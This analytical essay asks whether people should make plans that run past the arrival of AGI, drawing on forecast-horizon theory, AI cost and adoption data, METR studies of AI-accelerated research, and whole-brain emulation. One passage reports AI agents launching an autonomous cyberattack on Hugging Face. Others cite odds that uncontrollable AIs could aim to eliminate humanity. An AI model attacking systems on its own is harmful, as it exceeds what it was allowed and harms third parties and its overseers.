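Suppose a bakery needs 50 sacks of flour in January, 30 in February and 120 in March. Each delivery costs $100, whatever its size, and storing a sack for a month costs $1. Storing March's flour for even one month would cost $120, which is more than a new delivery, so the bakery will order again in March. Storing February's flour for a month costs only $30, so it should order 80 sacks in January. The baker can work this out without knowing anything about demand after March, so the January order would still be 80 sacks even if the town stopped buying bread in June.

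*Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model* (Wagner and Whitin, 1958) presents a general method for problems of this kind. It works because there is always a best plan in which the shelves are empty whenever a new order arrives. *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of a fifty-period problem. If the best plan for the first five periods alone includes an order in the fifth, then the best orders for the first four do not depend on demand in periods 6 to 50.

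Operations researchers call the fifth period a forecast horizon, the date beyond which information about the future no longer affects today's best decision. This date is often close. In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, Federgruen and Tzur (1994) found the shortest forecast horizon for each of 435 ordering problems they had generated. It usually covered only two or three orders. Horizons tended to be shorter when costs and demand varied more between periods, because a month with unusually cheap delivery or high demand is a good time to order almost regardless of what happens later. The planner already knew these costs and demand levels, so the finding does not mean that uncertainty makes planning easier.

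Many decisions have no such horizon. The bakery can ignore April because it starts again with empty shelves in March. A student choosing a medical degree gets no fresh start, because the benefits of the degree are spread over the next forty years and she can't get the years of study back.

Planners who can't prove that a horizon exists usually act as if one did. They plan a fixed distance ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again using what they have learned. Alden and Smith, in *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (1992), call this by far the most common planning procedure in practice. Electricity companies use it to decide when to charge batteries. In an example from *How long is long enough?* (2024), the operator plans more than 24 hours ahead but commits only to the first 24.

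Rolling plans have a drawback that production planners call "nervousness". The new plan may differ sharply from the old one, which other people may already have relied on. Rolling plans also change which methods work best. Wagner notes that when planners revise every period, a rough rule can beat a method that finds the exact best answer for a fixed number of periods.

A rolling plan may include steps that nobody expects to carry out as written. A company might pencil in a new factory for year fifteen because doing so helps it decide how much land to buy this year. Shlegeris's second wording would forbid that if AGI were likely to arrive by year ten. The test is sensible as advice about commitments, but a provisional plan for the factory can be useful even if the company never builds it, if it helps with that decision.

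### How much a planner loses by stopping early

Stopping at year τ can lead to a worse decision today, but there are limits to how much worse. Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021), in *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, proved that a rolling planner who looks τ periods ahead loses at most

2γ^τ × κ / (1 − γ)

compared with one who looks ahead forever. Here κ is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one period, and γ is the discount factor, the value today of 1 to be received next period. Because γ is below 1, the limit shrinks by the same proportion with every extra period. The result requires that each period's uncertainties follow the same pattern, so it would not cover a world that AGI had changed but not ended.

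The result covers the case s = 0, because a constant chance of losing everything has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Suppose a planner will accept a loss no larger than κ, one year's worth of the largest possible gain. By the formula, the planner must look 141 years ahead with 3 percent interest and no AGI, but only 31 years ahead if we add a 7 percent hazard rate. These are worst cases, and most planners could stop much sooner. But 31 years is far past the median arrival time of 9.9 years, so even someone who fully accepts Shlegeris's test can't use this result to justify stopping at the median.

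*Rolling Planning Horizons* (Lee and Denardo, 1986) gives the limit a more practical meaning. In the ordering problem, the most a planner can lose by stopping at a given date equals the value of perfect information about everything after it. A person deciding whether to plan past AGI could ask how much they would pay, for the sake of this year's decision, to know what the world will be like afterwards. They can safely stop there if the amount is very small, but better forecasts may be worth buying if it is large.

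Looking further ahead helps only when the forecasts are good enough. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* tested this in a 2025 simulation of a controller that replans at every step. With perfect forecasts, the controller's errors fell exponentially as it looked further ahead. When all of its data was noisy, it still did well at low noise levels, but above a certain level its calculations broke down and its errors became very large. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes the point past which more information could not change a decision from the planning distance that earns the most money when forecasts are uncertain.

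If forecasts of the world after AGI are inaccurate enough, using them could make this year's decision worse. That possibility gives a planner a reason to end a plan at AGI, whether or not the later steps would work.

### Irrelevant steps and futile steps

A later step can be well worth taking even if it is irrelevant to today's decision. The baker has no reason to plan next December's flour order now, because it has no effect on January's order. But the bakery will need flour in December, so the baker has good reason to expect to place that order.

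A later step can also matter a great deal to today's decision because it is futile. If AGI is going to put doctors out of work in year twelve, the student's plan to practise medicine in year twenty is futile, so she should reconsider starting the degree. To find that out, she has to consider what happens after AGI arrives.

Shlegeris's test is whether the later steps of a plan would be futile. Forecast horizons also support avoiding detailed plans for the distant future, but only because later steps don't affect the current decision. That reason is weaker, and it would apply just as well if AGI were never coming. Someone who puts off planning for that reason should expect to plan the later steps when the time comes and keep enough money and freedom to do so, while someone who thinks those steps are futile can spend the money now.

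### Where the formulas break down

The figures above assume a constant hazard rate. Suppose instead that AGI can't arrive in the next five years and has a hazard rate of 14 percent after that. With s = 0, a payoff of 100 due in five years is worth 86 today, up from 61. The ten-year payoff is still worth 37, but the thirty-year payoff falls from 5 to about 1. The more the risk is concentrated around one date, the more abruptly the value of payoffs drops around that date. Shlegeris's example of aliens who are sure to invade in a year is the extreme case.

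Planners also don't know the hazard rate. If it is equally likely to be 2 or 12 percent, the average is still 7 percent, but the thirty-year payoff is worth about 12, more than twice the table's figure. Nearly all of that value comes from the chance that the rate is 2 percent. Ten years without AGI would raise that chance from 50 to 73 percent, so a good planner would become more willing to make long plans as the years passed without it.

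The formulas also assume that the planner can't influence the event. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, nobody can spend money to bring the invention forward, delay it or change what it does. But people who work on AI safety are trying to change what AGI does, and the value of their work depends on its arrival.

Suppose their research is worth 100 on the day AGI arrives, but only if it is ready by then. With the same interest and hazard rates, it is worth 70 today if it is ready now, 52 if it will take three years and 26 if it will take ten. Raising the hazard rate to 14 percent increases the value of finished research to 82 and cuts the value of the ten-year project to 15. If AGI is likely to arrive sooner, finished research is worth more but there is less time to do it, so people who expect AGI soon should choose projects they can finish quickly.

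The surviving share, s, is probably the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Someone who thinks that AGI is equally likely to ruin a plan or leave it untouched can set s at 0.5 and use the middle column of the table, because averaging the plan's value in the two cases gives the same result. For the thirty-year plan, a mistake about s can matter more than a large mistake about timing. Halving the hazard rate while s stays at 0 raises the plan's value from 5 to 14, whereas raising s from 0 to 1 raises it to 41.

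## Whether AGI would make later plans useless

How useful a plan would be after AGI depends partly on how much AGI costs to run. Shlegeris raised this as the main objection to his own claim that AGI would be a big deal. Suppose a machine could do any intellectual work that a person can do, but cost $500,000 an hour. That is $1 billion over a 2,000-hour working year, which is more than almost anyone makes, so the machine would have hardly any customers. Shlegeris thought AGI at that price "just does not change the world very much".

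He thought life would get "pretty interesting" if AGI cost $100 an hour, about what a well-trained professional costs in a rich country. At $10 it would be "really, really wild", and at $1 "just absurd". So his advice against specific plans that run past AGI applies to cheap AGI. Most plans would still make sense if a system could do everything but only at a price that few besides hedge funds would pay.

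He did expect AGI to become cheap to run. People he trusted had estimated that renting as much computing power as a brain uses would cost about $6 an hour, though he stressed that the number was very uncertain. He also expected training to cost far more than running, so an AGI that cost $500,000 an hour to run would probably be too expensive to build.

### A threshold several years wide

Shlegeris suggested imagining that AGI first costs $10,000 an hour and that the price halves every 18 months. The price then reaches P dollars an hour after

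1.5 × log₂(10,000 / P) years

which comes to about 10 years for $100 and 15 years for $10. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour would face a cheaper machine after eight and a half years, and a bookkeeper who charges $20 after more than thirteen. Both might read about AGI on the day it arrived, but the date alone wouldn't tell either of them when to stop planning.

His own guess was that the price might fall faster, by a factor of ten for a couple of years (which seems to mean tenfold each year), or even more quickly. At tenfold a year, the drop from $10,000 to $10 would take three years. Someone with a twenty-year plan can treat a three-year drop as a single event without much error, but a fifteen-year drop would last for most of the plan.

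Neither schedule accounts for scarcity. If AGI cost $10 an hour to run and did $100 worth of work in that hour, employers would compete for the chips, and the hourly price of AGI would stay well above $10 until manufacturers had made enough chips. A planner should therefore watch what buyers actually pay.

### What an hour of AI work costs in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's own research staff use AI. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents (AI systems that carry out many steps of work on their own) ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked.

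If the top tenth of the staff use at least $7,000 a day each and the next four-tenths use at least $600, the average person uses at least $940 a day. That buys about 25 hours of running time, so an hour costs at least about $38. It could cost much more, because the published figures don't show how much the heaviest users spend.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This speed brings the cost of an hour's worth of human work below the agent's hourly price, but failed attempts and the time people spend checking raise it. The resulting cost is probably near the price of a professional, the level at which Shlegeris thought life would get interesting.

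But this is the price of the work that AI can do, and AI can't yet do all of it. In Shlegeris's exercise, a machine that can do everything starts out too expensive and gets cheaper. In practice, AI work became affordable before AI could do everything, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge the results. In the six months before the figures came out, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So the price condition is nearly met, but AI is not yet general enough to count as AGI.

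### How cheap AGI could ruin a plan

A firm that wants another experienced accountant has to find someone with years of training, but it needs only more computing power to run another copy of an AI accountant. The copy can run day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, over four times what a person works. If it cost $10 an hour to run, it could do a full-time employee's 2,000 hours of work for $20,000 a year. A human applicant could not ask for much more than that unless the employer wanted a person for some other reason.

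AGI would ruin plans that depend on selling intellectual work, but it would help plans that depend on buying it. For example, a woman who plans to open a shop in year twelve would benefit from the lower cost of legal work and bookkeeping, as long as her customers still had money to spend.

Cheap AGI could also do research. If all research ran ten times faster, a ten-year plan would span a century's worth of new technology. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, considers a more extreme case, an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives even odds that such a system will exist within ten years of AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

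He also gives a good reason for doubt, which is that people usually need to use and tinker with one generation of technology before they can invent the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, nobody can go through a hundred generations in one year, however clever the inventor is.

The worst case for a planner is that AGI, or whoever owns it, has different goals from the planner's. Shlegeris pointed out that people have arranged the world to suit themselves, and that a powerful system might rearrange it for some other purpose. Alexander gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs people can no longer stop will aim to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30 percent chance that something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as a regime with abhorrent values that controls the AI. That makes a 44 percent chance of one or the other. These are one person's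 guesses, and he calls himself more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety.

AGI could cause this kind of failure even if it were too expensive for ordinary employers, since a government might pay $10,000 an hour for a system that kept it in power. But the system's aims would have to matter in practice. A member of Shlegeris's audience described an AGI that wouldn't meet this condition because it refused to help anybody and had no interest in doing harm. Shlegeris agreed that such an AGI would not be a big deal but thought it unlikely.

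A mild version of the problem has already appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents launched an autonomous cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it tightened its security. In August it further restricted one of them, Astra, because of what the model might be able to do in a cyberattack. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent over the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. People were still able to stop the system, and they reacted within weeks.

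### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect institutions to have much more time than this. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed much of life over several decades. An AI method has to become a useful product before people can learn to use it and organisations can rearrange their work around it. Rearranging the work is usually the slowest step.

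Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in fields where a mistake can kill someone, and they think much of people's work will become directing and checking AI.

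If they are right, the banks, courts and universities that a plan relies on will mostly still be there, and will change slowly enough for a planner to notice. But some plans could still fail on that timescale. Electrification took about forty years, or one working life, and a student who chose a career at the start and never reconsidered could have gone badly wrong by the end. Slow adoption is a much better reason to keep revising a long plan than to fix its later steps now.

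Alexander replies that AGI could speed up its own adoption. Computers spread slowly partly because each company had to hire people to install them, secure them and train the staff. Similarly, the owner of an electrified factory had to find an engineer who understood motors. An AGI could do this kind of work itself. A company could sign a contract one day, and the system could start fitting itself into the company's software the next.

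This answers the part of the argument that concerns work, but some delays have other causes. A regulator might want two years of safety data, and a patient might want a human doctor. Alexander accepts this, and regulation is nearly the whole reason he thinks adoption might take more than ten years. He notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. Overall, he guesses there is a 25 percent chance that AI will take half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50 percent chance that it will do so within ten.

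He also argues that slow adoption of one generation of AI won't hold back the next. His median guess is that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will arrive four years after AGI. On that timeline, much better systems would probably exist before most offices had finished adopting the earlier ones. The forty-year history of the electric motor is a poor guide here because motors did not help to design their successors.

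Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of this in a late 2025 essay written with several of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario. They all agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people like Shlegeris is therefore about whether anything deserving the name AGI is close, and less about how its arrival would affect people's plans.

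OpenAI's data on its customers and staff support both sides. Its legal, finance and recruiting departments began using its coding agent, Codex, for most of their AI work around April 2026. They started later than the engineers but changed over much faster. By June the median lawyer there used 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. The lawyers switched to a tool for programmers within months, which few people would have expected, so people can evidently change their habits quickly when the tool is good and a nearby colleague can help.

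Adoption is far lower outside OpenAI. The company's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95 percent of weekly users at OpenAI have adopted plugins, which connect an agent to a company's own data and tools, compared with 21 percent at what it calls frontier firms and 9 percent at typical firms. Some difference is unsurprising, because OpenAI's staff are about as keen as users get. But a tenfold gap between OpenAI and typical firms, among people who already use the products every week, is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and agents haven't closed it by setting up the plugins themselves.

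### Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes a different part of the case, the idea that AI systems will quickly improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence.

Thorstad first considers how fast intelligence would have to grow for the idea to hold. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth, or 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. In one model from Nick Bostrom's work, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This kind of growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, is called hyperbolic. To show where assuming such growth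 can lead a forecaster, Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that projected an infinite number of people by 2026.

He thinks such growth needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow down:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (after inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, as each unit of research became eighteen times less productive.
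- A single slow step can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process can become as fast as anyone likes and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
- Chips need energy, factories and materials, and their parts are approaching the size of atoms.
- Performance tends to rise much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements.

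The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in the ability to design machines produce large differences in the machines. He cited Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing similar. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the same relationship will hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

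Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He divides the effort going into improving AI by how hard the next improvement is, and takes the result as the speed of progress:

speed of progress = optimisation power / recalcitrance

An intelligence explosion requires the effort put into improving a system to stay high while the difficulty of improving it stays low. Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting this plausible but too weak. For example, a system that had learned from a small collection of text would improve if it read the whole Library of Congress, but it can only do that once.

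These are good objections to an intelligence explosion, but a plan can fail without one. AGI at $10 an hour would upset most careers in knowledge work even if it never became more capable. Thorstad's point about slow steps also leaves room for a lot of change. A process that runs ten times faster and then hits a limit would still fit thirty years of research into three, which would affect most thirty-year plans. If he is right, people can expect the world after AGI to be easier to understand, because it would not contain minds a thousand times more capable than theirs, but they can't conclude that their jobs will still exist.

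### New evidence on self-improvement

Since Thorstad wrote, METR has spent eleven weeks looking for signs of self-improvement at Anthropic, another leading AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help.

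Doubling the pace takes more than doubling the researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Capabilities depend on both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally,

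speed of finding methods ∝ √labour

so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which pushes the current requirement up to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

Cotra's calculation already accounts for Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. It implies that AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce is growing no faster than before. The main question is whether better AI adds labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Cotra's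 simple extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

There are several reasons not to rely on that extension. The estimate of a doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Finally, the evidence covers about a year, so Thorstad's complaint about Turing could apply here too. A year of fast progress is still one stretch of the curve, though a far more relevant one than the 1940s.

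### What AI can do, and what the economy shows

Thorstad invited his opponents to find a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR has since supplied a candidate, the 50 percent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a given AI model would succeed half the time. An exponential curve fits the results much better than a straight line. It also fits better than a hyperbolic curve, at least for models released up to March 2025, so those early results did not support Bostrom's kind of growth.

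The measure has been rising faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 the best published figure was about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. The true figure for that model could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

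*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative analysis, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So the exponential curve is real, but it partly reflects the choice of human time as the unit, and Thorstad could reasonably say that it doesn't measure intelligence.

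A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day and a half of somebody's job. METR's tasks are less messy than real work, since they are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. The people it times are also new to the project, as a freelancer would be. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI complete 46 percent of the research tasks people give them that would take a person two to four hours.

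AI models do much worse when the standard is higher. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Benchmark trends implied 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal figures about 12 and 9 minutes, short enough that someone would have to check the AI's work throughout the day. Comparing the same models in both settings reduces the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

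Some of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, while benchmark designers mostly leave such tasks out. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. The internal figures would then understate the agents' ability, but this seems unlikely to explain most of a thirtyfold difference.

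METR has tried to make its tests more like real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing a new test of AI for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the resulting designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the models' failures on them did not surprise him.

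Yet AI has gone past what any person had managed in areas where a computer or an expert can check the answer. One of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. Someone who followed only the mathematics news in 2026 might conclude that AGI had arrived, though there was little sign of it in the economic statistics.

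The economist Jason Furman judged in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI were debatable and not large. Small gains so far don't rule out large ones later, as the slow start of the Industrial Revolution showed. The implications for planning depend on why the gains are small. If companies have been slow to adopt tools that already work, disruption is coming and could arrive without further progress in AI. If the tools still fail too often, or can't handle work that requires judgment, large gains will require better AI, and the lack of disruption in 2026 doesn't show how the economy would respond to AGI. Internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that unreliability explains much of the shortfall, since those companies are surely eager to use AI.

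### Plans made in 2020

Shlegeris gave his talk in January 2020, so a five-year plan made that month has already ended. AI has ruined a few such plans. A mathematician who planned to spend the 2020s and 2030s trying to be the first to solve the Navier–Stokes problem can no longer be first, although she may still want to understand the answer. Someone who hoped to write a set of software tasks that would challenge AI for a decade should have planned for a much shorter period. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as people took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

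Many other plans have changed without failing. A student who started a computer science degree in 2020, hoping to work in AI research, could well have got the job. She would now spend much of her day giving tasks to agents and checking the results, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Her plan would have succeeded even though any detailed idea she had of the daily work was wrong.

Most ordinary plans have worked out, including five-year plans that an alien invasion would have ruined. Someone who decided in 2020 to train as a nurse, buy a house and pay into a pension has had little reason to blame AI for any trouble.

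The plans that failed had goals with checkable answers that AI could reach without anybody's permission. A proof, for example, needs no licence and can be used without reorganising an institution. Better reasoning alone doesn't replace nursing, which also needs hands, a licence and patients willing to accept the nurse. To find which of their later steps are most exposed, a person could start by asking how much of each step has a checkable answer that AI could reach without permission.

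None of this shows what would happen after AGI in Shlegeris's sense, because no system can yet do all the intellectual work that people do. The nurse's plan has survived six years of narrower AI, but a thirty-year mortgage she took out in 2020 still has more than twenty years to run.

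## Whole-brain emulation and human genetic engineering

Shlegeris thought whole-brain emulation and human genetic engineering could each be a big deal, but they would affect long-term plans at very different speeds. Emulation could add a million experienced workers in the time it takes to copy files, while genetically engineered workers would have to grow up first. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons guesses that the first emulation of a human brain could be running by 2050, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. A thirty-year mortgage taken out in 2020 would end that year, when a child whose genes were edited in the 2030s would still be in school or barely out of it.

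### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a three-stage route: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

Technicians usually scan a dead brain. They fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to see the thinnest nerve fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across. Scanning a living brain in this much detail would be far harder. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris imagined attaching a tiny radio transmitter to every neuron to signal each time it fired, but pointed out that 100 billion transmitters would set the brain on fire.

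Software then has to turn the images into a model. It follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to each other), identifies cell types and estimates how each one responds. A computer then runs the model by updating every neuron from moment to moment. It also simulates a body for the brain to move and surroundings for it to see.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that to emulate a brain, researchers need only a full list of its parts and the rules by which the parts affect each other. They don't have to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can photocopy a page of Hungarian without being able to read it. But the method works only if researchers can ignore detail below some level. Physicists can do this with lasers, predicting a beam without following every atom, but not with turbulent water, where tiny disturbances change the large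 flows.

At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought a brain emulation could ignore details below a certain level, somewhere between the firing of whole neurons and the chemistry inside them. Two thought researchers might have to model protein complexes, at least at first. If the brain is like turbulent water and has no such level, emulation is impossible.

A program that only behaves like a person doesn't count as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. It might imitate her style very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it, for the same reasons she would.

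### Flies, mice and people

The fruit fly has the largest brain, by neuron count, that anyone has fully mapped. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. A 2025 preprint on the same map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, counts 166,691 neurons. A person has about 86 billion, or half a million times as many.

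A map of a brain's wiring can already reproduce some behaviour. In 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model of a female fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons. They fed sugar signals into its taste neurons and let activity spread along the mapped connections. The firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't learn, fly or court a mate.

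In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body with 87 joints. Its virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and starts to eat. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video that drew a lot of attention, and Eon said it had "uploaded" a fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest system. The brain model sends a few commands, such as "turn" or "go faster", and separate software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs. Eon's engineers set the strength of many brain-body links by hand. The fly has simulated vision, but what it sees hardly affects its behavior.

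Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed why a walking fly proves little. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained software to translate between them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the worm's roughly 300 neurons could make the fly walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that his own fly was "not a full blown copy".

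Brunton's result casts the most doubt on the walking, which depended on trained software in both projects. It casts less doubt on the feeding and grooming, because the Berkeley group had derived those from the wiring before anyone attached a body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also objects that Eon's fly seemed to have no modelled spinal cord. The new male map covers the nerve cord, the fly's nearest equivalent, so researchers can start to model it.

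Models of larger brains involve much more guesswork. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The published simulation shows the cortex at rest. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped this way is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons.

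Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. They used 14,000 graphics processors and needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of the usual number of synapses. The work shows that computers can run a simulation of roughly the right size, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such a simulation would think.

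In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models on ten features and found that none did well on all ten. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so some of the delay may reflect a lack of effort.

### Dates and prices

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost more than $7 billion, nearly all of it to pay people to check the software's tracing. Schons now expects it to cost between $100 million and a few hundred million. Google has software that cuts the checking about eightyfold, and other groups are learning to swell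 the tissue and give each neuron its own colour to make the neurons easier to follow. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about a cent per neuron.

Recording the activity of living neurons is harder than mapping their connections. The best recordings of the worm capture about half of its neurons, and only for a few minutes. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons out of 70 million. Recordings matter because much of the neurons' behaviour can't be determined from a map of their connections. For large brains, researchers will probably have to infer the activity from the structure, an approach Schons calls speculative.

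He expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s. He says a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much, which would extend the range to the end of the century. Faster AI might not help as much as people expect, because much of the work involves handling tissue and is limited by the speed of chemical processes.

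Sandberg and Bostrom also thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical models of neurons were detailed enough. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both forecasts extrapolate technological trends, and neither can show how detailed a model of the brain must be.

Like AGI, a working emulation would have to be cheap before it could upset most plans. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need 20,000 graphics processors today and would still run slowly. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per processor, that would cost $40,000 an hour, far too much for an ordinary employer. Shlegeris thought an emulation would probably cost more to run than his figure of $6 an hour for a brain's worth of computing.

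Sandberg and Bostrom found that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8.7. At the middle rate, the $40,000 price would fall to about $5 by 2048, and at the slowest rate to about $120. Simulating neurons in more detail would raise both figures, perhaps by a lot.

If scanning and modelling are the last problems researchers solve, whole-brain emulation could be affordable almost as soon as it works. Planners would then not have a decade of expensive early versions to warn them, although they could watch progress in emulating mouse brains.

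### Why copies would matter so much

Holden Karnofsky uses the term "digital people" for people who run on computers. His essay *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal*, part of the Cold Takes series, argues that digital people would change the world even more than a machine that made instant copies of people.

Copying matters because people produce ideas. Better ideas make a society richer, but rich societies tend to have fewer children, so the extra wealth doesn't produce many more people to have ideas. Digital people would remove that limit, because their work would pay for computers to run more digital people, who would have more ideas. Karnofsky expects this loop to produce an explosion in productivity.

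Digital people could also run faster than the rest of us. At a hundred times normal speed, a team could finish ten years of thinking in about five weeks. They would still have to wait for any experiment that involved growing a plant or building a bridge.

Karnofsky's other main concern is that whoever ran the computers could control a whole society. They could put it in a virtual world that reset itself whenever, say, a certain religion gained or lost its dominance. He thinks the people in charge at the start might lock in a society's values for billions of years. A plan that depended on later changing a law or winning an election would have no chance in such a society.

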